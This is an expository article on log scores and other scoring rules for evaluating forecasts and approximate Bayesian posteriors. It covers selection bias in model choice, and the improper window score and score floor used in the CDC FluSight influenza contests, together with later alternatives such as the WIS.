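The extra width is an error, but it raises the score because it makes up for noise that the model leaves out. If both coefficients have a posterior variance of s², the predictive variance at x is 1 + s²(1 + x²). The widest approximation has an s² of about 0.34, so its predictive variance averages about 1.7, compared with barely more than 1 for the exact posterior. The true noise variance averages 1.8. By this calculation, the widest approximation gains roughly 0.09 nats per forecast over the exact posterior.

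The same thing happens with SWAG, a standard algorithm that nobody has deliberately distorted. It approximates a posterior by running an optimiser near the best parameter values and fitting a normal distribution to the values it passes through. The user must choose a step size, and might well choose the one with the best test score. Deshpande and colleagues fit a straight line to 500 observations from a curve, using five different step sizes. The largest step size gives the highest score and the worst approximation. Its interval for the slope is [−4.46, 0.74], compared with [−1.96, −1.79] for the exact posterior.

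The exact posterior is also flawed here, because the model assumes far too little noise and so makes it too narrow. Its interval excludes −2, the slope of the best straight line through this curve. Allowing for the actual scatter around the line would give an interval of roughly [−2.2, −1.6], which includes −2 and leaves no doubt that the slope is negative. The approximation with the highest score is much too wide even compared with this interval, which doesn't rely on the model's noise assumption.

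### Three distances

A researcher evaluating an approximate posterior might want to know any of three distances, and the log score estimates only one of them. The score seems to test the approximation because the posterior determines the forecast.

| Question | Distance that answers it | Does the log score estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approximation forecast new data well? | From the true distribution of the data to the approximate predictive density | Yes, up to a constant |
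| Does it reproduce the exact model's forecasts? | From the exact predictive density to the approximate one | No |
| Does it reproduce the exact model's conclusions about the parameters? | From the exact posterior to the approximate one | No |

If the exact predictive density matched the true distribution, the score would also measure how well an approximation reproduces the exact forecasts. When the model is wrong, the two distributions can be far apart, and an approximation can get closer to the true distribution by moving away from the exact predictive density.

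When data are scarce, a higher score can go with worse estimates even if the model is correct. Deshpande and colleagues draw ten observations from a line with a slope of −2 and an intercept of −1, and fit a model with the correct form and noise variance. Two of the widened approximations score significantly higher than the exact posterior. The score falls again with further widening, so it does not consistently rise or fall as the approximation gets worse.

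This is consistent with the argument for Bayesian forecasting. Because the log score is proper, no approximation can have a higher expected score than the exact predictive density when that expectation is averaged over the posterior. But the average covers every parameter value that the posterior gives some probability, and the test data come from just one of them.

Suppose outcomes come from N(μ, 1), and that after ten observations the posterior for μ has a variance of 0.1. If the posterior mean misses μ by 0.6, the forecast from the exact posterior has a variance of 1.1 and scores 0.166 nats below the true distribution on average. A forecast with the same mean and a variance of 1.36 would score only 0.154 nats below it. A somewhat wider forecast scores better than the exact one whenever the posterior mean is off by more than one posterior standard deviation. With a flat prior, this happens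 in about a third of samples, and a somewhat narrower forecast scores better in the rest. We therefore can't tell from a single training set which approximation is more accurate, even with an unlimited test set.

### Whether more data would solve the problem

An anonymous referee suggested to Deshpande and colleagues that the effect should disappear in large samples if the model is correct. The posterior then concentrates on the true parameters, so the exact predictive density converges to the true distribution, and a density close to one is also close to the other. Deshpande and colleagues accept the argument but reply that almost every model of real data is wrong, and that a researcher with enough data to leave no uncertainty about the parameters has little reason to calculate a posterior.

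Another difficulty with the referee's argument is that the score becomes less sensitive to the posterior as the sample grows. After 1,000 observations from N(μ, 1), doubling the posterior standard deviation doubles the width of the interval for μ but lowers the expected score by only about two millionths of a nat per forecast.

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) studies posteriors computed by raising the likelihood to a chosen power before applying Bayes' rule. A power below one widens the posterior. The paper's general result is that the choice of power can affect forecasts in small samples but has no meaningful effect in moderate to large ones, where looking for the power with the best predictive performance is therefore an ill-defined problem. With more data, the score thus cannot strongly favour a bad posterior or identify a good one.

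### Close in KL divergence, far apart in mean

Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) prove in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that a forecast with a very small KL divergence from the truth need not have nearly the right mean and variance. They study approximate posteriors and take the average in the divergence over the approximation, so their examples apply to forecasts if we treat the approximation as the truth and the exact posterior as the forecast.

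For the variance, suppose the true distribution is N(0,1) and the forecast is a Student t distribution with slightly more than two degrees of freedom. As the degrees of freedom approach two, the variance of the forecast grows without limit, but the divergence stays below 0.12 nats. With 2.02 degrees of freedom, the variance is 101. A normal forecast with double the true standard deviation has a divergence of 0.32 nats. The t forecast has a smaller divergence because its density near the centre is about right and its large variance comes from the far tails, which contain little probability.

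The example for the mean uses Weibull distributions, which are defined on the positive numbers and have longer tails when the shape parameter k is smaller. The forecast's k is always half that of the true distribution.

| Shape parameter of the truth | True mean | Forecast mean | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 40,320 | 0.29 |

Squaring every possible outcome in one row gives the next row. This does not change the KL divergence, but it can move the means arbitrarily far apart. In the last row, the error in the mean is about 200 true standard deviations. Guaranteeing a small error in the mean therefore takes more than a small KL divergence. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) bounds that error only when the variances are not too large.

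The 2-Wasserstein distance does provide a guarantee. It measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Huggins and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε and so do the standard deviations. Deshpande and colleagues use it to judge their approximate posteriors for this reason. Unlike the KL divergence, it depends on the units of the outcome, as errors in means and standard deviations do.

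### Density curves for data that come in steps

When outcomes can take only certain values, the gain in score from putting narrow spikes on those values can be much larger than any real difference between forecasts. Suppose an outcome is a whole number from 0 to 255, each equally likely. The best possible forecast gives each value a probability of 1/256 and scores −5.55. A density made of 256 narrow normal spikes, one on each value, scores −1.86 if each spike has a standard deviation of 0.01. Making the spikes ten times narrower adds another 2.30 nats to the score, and each further tenfold narrowing adds the same amount.

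Digital images have this form because each pixel has one of 256 brightness levels. In *RNADE*, Uria, Murray and Larochelle (2013) score models on 63 of the 64 pixels in each square image patch. Making the spikes on those pixels ten times narrower would add 145 nats per patch. Their best model and the strongest competing one differ by only 0.7 nats.

The usual remedy is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every value before fitting and scoring. A narrow spike then misses nearly all the outcomes. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show that the resulting score has a clear meaning. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model gives to the interval from x to x + 1, which is also the average of its density q over that interval. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

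average of ln q(x + u) over the noise u ≤ ln Q(x)

The score on the noisy data therefore cannot exceed the log score of a genuine forecast of the original values. The two scores are equal if the density is flat within each interval.

Adding noise is now standard practice in image modelling, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025). The paper also reports that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, score lower because they are trained on data with normal noise but tested on data with uniform noise.

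Spikes can also appear when one variable is an exact function of the others. Earlier researchers had subtracted the average brightness from each image patch, so the first 63 pixels determined the last one. Uria and colleagues found that their model put a very thin spike on the correct value of the last pixel, so they left that pixel out of the score. They consider the earlier published scores difficult to interpret. An economist who scored forecasts of total spending together with all of its components would face the same problem.

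A second measure of accuracy offers some protection. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) reports that the organisers of the Southampton forecasting contest where the spikes caused trouble also scored point forecasts. Narrowing a spike doesn't change the forecast's mean, so it cannot reduce the squared error.

### Choosing the winner from many models

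So far the models' scores have been accurate estimates of their expected scores. With little data and many candidates, the estimates are noisy, and the highest one is likely to be too high. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, write each model's estimated score as its true expected score plus an error. Even if the error averages zero for every model, the model with the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error, so the selected model's score is biased upward.

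The test uses simulated regressions with 100 explanatory variables, of which 15 affect the outcome. The samples contain 100, 200 or 400 observations, and the variables come in groups of five with correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within each group. Each combination has 50 simulated data sets, and the chosen models are checked on 1,000 new observations. The search starts with no variables and at each step adds the one that raises the estimated score most. A complete search compares 5,050 models.

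When cross-validated log scores guide the choice of variables, these estimates rise far above the scores on new data as the search proceeds. The estimates and the scores on new data agree on average for the model with no variables and the model with all 100, because neither requires choosing variables. With 100 observations, the selected models forecast about as badly as the model with no variables, or worse. The gap between the estimates and the scores on new data narrows with more data but remains at 400 observations. Results on real data are similar, with considerable bias for three of the four classification data sets, including two medical ones with about 60 patients and more than 1,500 variables.

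None of the ten selection methods found a model that forecast better on average than Bayesian model averaging over the possible sets of variables. Model averaging did better here than in the earlier examples of two wrong models, partly because the candidates in the simulations include the true regression. The most reliable selection method was projection, which fits a small model to the averaged model's predictions instead of to the noisy data.

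McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, estimate how large a lead to expect by chance. Suppose K models are equally good, and their estimated score differences from a baseline are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The highest difference will then be about σ times the (K − 0.5)/K quantile of the standard normal distribution.

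| Number of equally good models | Expected highest lead, in multiples of σ | Lead in nats if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.29 | 6.6 |

Here, we should expect the best of 100 equally good models to lead by five nats, which would usually count as strong evidence in a comparison of only two models. McLatchie and Vehtari consider it safe to choose between two models when the lead is more than four nats. When comparing many models, they treat the best one as equivalent to the baseline if its lead is below the value from the formula.

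The bias accumulates in a step-by-step search. If the gain at a step is small enough to be due to chance, they subtract 1.5 times the expected highest lead from it. The factor is greater than one because a model that looks unusually good in cross-validation tends to be somewhat worse than average on new data. The value 1.5 is based on a single published example, so they also repeat some experiments with factors of 1 and 2.

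In simulations like those of Piironen and Vehtari, the corrected scores stop rising at about the point where extra variables stop helping on new data. The correction still understates the bias when there are as many variables as observations, and it overcorrects on one real data set. Its main advantage is speed, since it needs only the scores the researcher already has. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire search with a different part of the data held back each time, makes fewer assumptions but can take far longer. If the best scores are extreme enough to suggest a distribution with infinite variance, McLatchie and Vehtari advise using nested cross-validation or a bootstrap, which resamples the data.

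A model chosen by a biased score can still be a good choice. In another of their simulations, with up to 100 models and 100 observations, the selected model's score was clearly too high, but the model forecast new data almost as well as the best candidate. In such a case, the researcher can keep the model and only needs to re-estimate its accuracy on data not used in the search.

### Matching the score to the purpose

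Deshpande and colleagues consider the log score suitable for some uses but not all, and they advise researchers to state the goal of an analysis and choose a measure that suits it. They suggest squared error for comparing forecasts of a mean. If the variance matters too, they suggest the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only a forecast's mean and variance and ranks forecasts as the log score of a normal density with those two values would. In the Laplace example, the log score of this normal density is −1.419 for the normal model and −1.444 for the Laplace model, so the ranking reverses and agrees with the RMSE.

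They recommend comparing an approximate posterior with an exact answer where one exists, or with a long run of a simulation method known to be reliable. Another check is to simulate data sets from the model with known parameters and see whether the approximate intervals contain those parameters as often as they should. These checks take more work than computing a test score, but they assess the parameter estimates directly.

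Theis and colleagues give similar advice for image models, where people often care whether the generated pictures look real. Suppose a model with an excellent score is altered to produce pure noise 99 per cent of the time and its usual pictures otherwise. Its score falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image, while the scores of different models of small colour images can differ by thousands of nats. The altered model would be useless for generating pictures, but it could still fill in missing parts of a real photograph almost as well as before. A real photograph is so improbable under the noise component that the original model determines the answer.

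## Influenza forecasting contests that altered the log score

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) altered the log score in FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest it has run since the 2013–14 season. It gave credit for near misses and set a minimum score. Either change makes the score improper, meaning that forecasters can expect a higher score by reporting something other than what they believe.

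Up to the 2019–20 season, teams in the contest forecast the percentage of doctor visits made by patients with flu-like symptoms, weighted by state population. Each week, they forecast seven quantities for the whole country and, optionally, for ten regions: the percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the season's highest percentage, the week of that peak, and the week the season begins. CDC divided the possible outcomes into bins, and teams gave a probability for each.

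According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, CDC judged the first season's forecasts qualitatively, introduced the log score in 2014–15 and altered it before the 2015–16 season. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019) describe the rules for 2014–15 and 2015–16 in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* gives the rules for the next three seasons, and *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* reports the return to a single bin in 2019–20.

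| Season | Width of the percentage bins | Bins that counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 1 point | The outcome's bin |
| 2015–16 | 0.5 points | The outcome's bin and one on each side |
| 2016–17 to 2018–19 | 0.1 points | The outcome's bin and five on each side |
| 2019–20 | 0.1 points | The outcome's bin |

The two timing targets used one-week bins. From 2015–16 to 2018–19, a forecast's score for these targets was the log of the total probability it gave to the correct week and the weeks just before and after it. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* gives the example of a forecast with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for weeks 44, 45 and 46. If the season starts in week 45, the score is ln 0.6, or −0.51, whereas the ordinary log score would be ln 0.3, or −1.20.

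The CDC also reported "skill", the exponential of the mean log score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities counted toward the score. In 2015–16, the median team's skill was 0.66 for national forecasts one week ahead. When McGowan and colleagues rescored the same season's forecasts under the 2014–15 rules, the median was 0.34.

### A floor for zero probabilities

If a team gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred, its total score for the season would be minus infinity. A team can do this by accident if it simulates 1,000 epidemics and counts how many end in each bin, because any bin that no simulation reaches gets zero probability. CDC raised every score below −10, including minus infinity, to −10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

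In *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States* (2019), Reich, Brooks and colleagues compared 22 models over seven seasons and applied the floor to 2,648 scores, 0.8 per cent of the total. If all of these scores came from forecasts that gave the outcome zero probability, a floor of −20 would have lowered the average score by another 0.08 nats. Some models may have received the floor score much more often than others, so the choice of floor could change a close ranking.

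CDC also gave missing forecasts a score of −10. A team that missed a third of the weeks and forecast perfectly in the rest would have a mean score of −3.33 and a skill of 0.04. Under the 2015–16 rules, a team that gave all 27 percentage bins equal probability every week would have a skill of 0.11. Low skill could therefore reflect late entry rather than poor forecasts. Four of the 14 models in 2015–16 started late.

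The floor alone makes the score improper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Once a forecaster's probability for a bin is below 1 in 22,000, lowering it to zero doesn't change the score for that bin, and the forecaster can move that probability to likelier bins. Moving it raises the expected score even for bins with a probability of up to about 1 in 8,000. But the gain is tiny, at most about 0.006 nats per forecast with 131 bins.

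Forecasters can protect themselves from very low scores without any change to the scoring rule. If a team multiplies all its probabilities by 0.99 and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over the 131 bins, its ordinary log score on any forecast drops by at most 0.01 nats and can never be lower than −9.5.

### Why a wider window rewards false forecasts

CDC often revised the percentages after first publishing them, and McGowan and colleagues explain that CDC introduced the window to reduce the effect of these revisions on the scores. Reich and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the figures eventually changed by more than half a percentage point, and that in one region more than half of them changed by that much.

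The windows for neighbouring outcomes overlap, which is a problem because the same probability can count towards several of them. Suppose a forecaster believes the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, each with probability 1/3. An honest forecast would report those probabilities, but the forecaster could instead falsely give week 4 a probability of 1.

| Week of the peak | Honest forecast, window score | False forecast, window score | Honest forecast, log score | False forecast, log score |
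|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | −∞ |
| 4 | ln 1 = 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 5 | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | −∞ |
| Expected score | −0.27 | 0 | −1.10 | −∞ |

With the window, the false forecast never scores worse than the honest one, even though it assigns probability 1 to an outcome that the forecaster thinks has only a one-in-three chance.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (Bracher, 2019) gives this example and a general explanation. If the window score counts d extra bins on each side, a forecast can be blurred by replacing each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. The window score equals the ordinary log score of the blurred forecast plus the constant ln(2d + 1). Because the ordinary log score is proper, a forecaster does best by submitting a forecast that, once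 blurred, matches their belief, and such a forecast must be sharper than the belief.

Blurring over eleven bins of 0.1 points adds 0.10 to the variance of a forecast. A forecaster who believes the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (a variance of 0.25) should therefore submit a variance of about 0.15, or a standard deviation of 0.39, to maximize the expected window score. Doing so raises the expected window score by roughly 0.025 nats but lowers the expected log score by about 0.08. Models that are overconfident by mistake gain an advantage for the same reason.

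The best forecast to submit can also have a different most likely outcome from the forecaster's true belief. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster believes that week 2 has a probability of 0.6 and divides the rest among weeks 3 to 6. The best submission gives week 3 a probability of about 0.91 and week 5 the rest, which leaves week 2 with a probability of zero.

Wide bins that do not overlap would keep the score proper, because it is then the ordinary log score for a coarser outcome. The 2014–15 rules used such bins. Their weakness is that a revision from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent moves the outcome into a different bin. Teams could account for this honestly by including their uncertainty about revisions in their probabilities, since they knew CDC would use the figures available at the end of the season.

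### Bracher's criticism and its effect on rankings

To see whether the flaw mattered in practice, Bracher took the national forecasts that a Los Alamos National Laboratory team had submitted in 2016–17 and adjusted them to exploit the window. The adjustment used only the team's stated probabilities, not the outcomes.

| Target | Original window score | Adjusted window score |
|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
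| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Start of the season | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak percentage | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The scores improved on all seven targets. Many of the adjusted forecasts were spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

Gains of this size could change a ranking. In the comparison by Reich and colleagues, the Los Alamos model had an average skill of 0.47 for national forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and five other models had between 0.48 and 0.53. The adjustment raised the Los Alamos model's mean score on these targets by about 0.07 nats. If the model had gained as much in all seven seasons and the other models' scores had stayed the same, its skill would have risen to about 0.51, roughly level with the third-best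 model.

This calculation shows what a team could have gained by gaming the score, but there is no evidence that any team tried. Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had done so deliberately, but warned that teams might do so unintentionally by tuning their models to the score. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* states that a network of FluSight teams did not alter its forecasts to exploit the window. Most of its individual models were tuned to the ordinary log score, but its combined forecasts were tuned to the window score, and that tuning could have exploited the window unintentionally.

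Reich and colleagues replied to Bracher by discussing how useful different scores are for public health. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that the window score was improper, but defended it as easy to interpret and noted that public health officials had designed it to reflect a practically important level of accuracy. They also cited a suggestion that, in large samples, an improper score derived from a proper one may make little difference. Bracher's results give reason not to rely on that suggestion here, because a larger sample does not remove the advantage of a forecast that is too sharp. Interpretability is a stronger argument, but CDC could have kept that benefit by publishing the window score alongside a proper one, as Bracher proposed. CDC dropped the window for the 2019–20 season but kept the floor. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data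 for small geographic units* attributes the removal of the window to this exchange.

### How severe the penalty should be

The window gave credit for near misses, and the floor limited the severity of the log score, which Selten had earlier criticised as too sensitive to small probabilities. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100,000, the expected loss in log score is about 1,800 times as large as when the forecaster says 49.9 per cent and the true probability is 50 per cent. The Brier score penalises the two errors almost equally, because each forecast is off by about a tenth of a percentage point.

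In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse and colleagues (2023) recognise the log score's theoretical advantages but consider it not very robust, because it penalises an occasional misguided forecast so heavily.

Defenders of the log score answer that such errors are expensive for anyone who bets or sells insurance on the forecast. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, interpret score differences as winnings from bets. Suppose forecaster B sells tickets that pay one dollar if a given bin is correct, each priced at B's probability for that bin. Forecaster A spends all of A's money on tickets, divided among the bins in proportion to A's own probabilities. If A gave the correct bin 0.3 and B gave it 0.2, A's money grows by a factor of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. These factors multiply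 over many rounds, so the log of A's total growth equals A's summed log score minus B's. If A gave the correct bin zero probability, A loses everything, so a score of minus infinity is accurate.

A health department does not lose its whole budget when a forecast gave no probability to what happened, and it can revise its plans the following week. But it does suffer if a severe season comes after it has treated one as practically impossible, so it still has reason to want some penalty for that error.

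### One surprise under four scores

The main alternatives are the CRPS and the weighted interval score (WIS), which both measure distance in the units of the outcome. The CRPS equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single value. The WIS needs only the median and a set of forecast intervals. For an 80 per cent interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The WIS is a weighted average of these penalties and the median's absolute error. Bracher, Ray and colleagues show that the WIS can be split into penalties for the forecast's width, for predicting too much and for predicting too little.

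Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed a log score that concentrates on one region, such as high values. If the outcome falls in that region, the forecast gets its ordinary log score. If not, it gets the log of the total probability it gave to outcomes outside the region. This treats all outcomes outside the region as a single event, so the score remains proper. A forecaster who moved all the probability into the region would score minus infinity whenever the outcome fell outside it, unlike in Amisano and Giacomini's weighted test.

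Suppose two forecasts of the flu percentage are normal with a mean of 3, a narrow one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a wide one with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows their scores in an ordinary week, when the outcome is 3.2, and in a surprising week, when it is 5.5. The tail score concentrates on values above 5, and the WIS uses the median and 11 intervals. The CRPS and WIS have a minus sign so that higher is better. The last column shows how many ordinary weeks the narrow forecast needs to make up for one surprising week.

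| Score | Narrow, at 3.2 | Wide, at 3.2 | Narrow, at 5.5 | Wide, at 5.5 | Ordinary weeks per surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.31 | −0.94 | −12.73 | −4.04 | 14 |
| CRPS | −0.15 | −0.25 | −2.22 | −1.94 | 3 |
| WIS | −0.13 | −0.23 | −2.13 | −1.75 | 4 |
| Tail score | 0.00 | −0.02 | −12.73 | −4.04 | 380 |

All four scores rate the narrow forecast better in the ordinary week and the wide one better after the surprise, but they differ in how much the surprise counts. The CRPS and WIS penalties eventually grow in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, whereas the log-score penalty for a normal forecast grows with the square of that distance. With FluSight's 0.1-point bins and floor of −10, about six ordinary weeks would offset the narrow forecast's loss in the surprise week.

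The tail score keeps the full penalty for the surprise and removes most of the reward for accuracy in ordinary weeks, so Selten's objection still applies. It suits a user who cares only about severe outbreaks. The narrow forecast puts the probability of a percentage above 5 at about 1 in 32,000, and the wide one puts it at 1 in 44. An insurer pricing a contract that pays a million dollars in that event would charge about $32 using the narrow forecast, but the fair price under the wide forecast is about $22,750. The two forecasts are equally useful to someone who orders supplies in proportion to the expected number of patients, because they have the same mean.

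The log score and the WIS can also rank forecasts of a single outcome differently. Bracher, Ray and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has the higher log score, but the other has the smaller WIS penalty, 88.9 compared with 105.3, because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. Both penalties are from the paper's *Correction* (2022).

### FluSight since the pandemic

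CDC did not hold the contest in 2020–21, when there was little influenza. Since 2021–22 the main target has been the weekly number of patients admitted to hospital with influenza. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) evaluates the earlier seasons by the exponential of the log score. For the four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25, it uses the WIS, calculated on log-transformed counts and relative to a baseline.

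The format of the forecasts favoured this change. During the pandemic, a US project collected COVID-19 forecasts from many teams as intervals and quantiles, which do not determine a density at the outcome. Bracher, who had criticised the window score, and Reich, who had defended it, co-wrote the 2020 paper on the WIS. That paper treats proper scores as the standard tools for evaluating forecasts.

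CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scores models relative to a baseline that predicts admissions will stay at their latest level. A ratio below one means that a model did better than the baseline. CDC takes logs of the counts so that large states do not dominate the score. Forecasting 1,100 admissions when the actual count is 1,000 is an error of 100, while forecasting 11 when the actual count is 10 is an error of one, but the two errors are equal on the log scale.

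Only one of the 28 models in that evaluation did better than CDC's combined forecast, the median of the submitted forecasts, and nine did worse than the baseline. CDC also reports how often the outcome fell within each model's 50 and 95 per cent intervals. It now excludes models that submitted less than 75 per cent of the forecasts, instead of penalising each missing forecast.

Averaging a proper score the wrong way can make it improper. CDC describes the relative WIS as a ratio of geometric means. If these means are taken over individual forecasts, a model needs only one forecast with every quantile equal to the observed count, and therefore a WIS of zero, to get a geometric mean of zero. That is the best possible result, however bad the model's other forecasts were. Taking the arithmetic mean of each model's WIS before calculating any ratio avoids this problem.

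In 2025–26 the teams forecast hospital admissions for the current week and the next two (CDC, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025*). By February, 29 groups were contributing 37 eligible forecasts in a single week (CDC, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*). CDC also published forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to influenza (*Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages*, 2026). The Flu MetroCast Hub, a related contest for metropolitan areas, named the WIS as one of its measures for the 2025–26 season.
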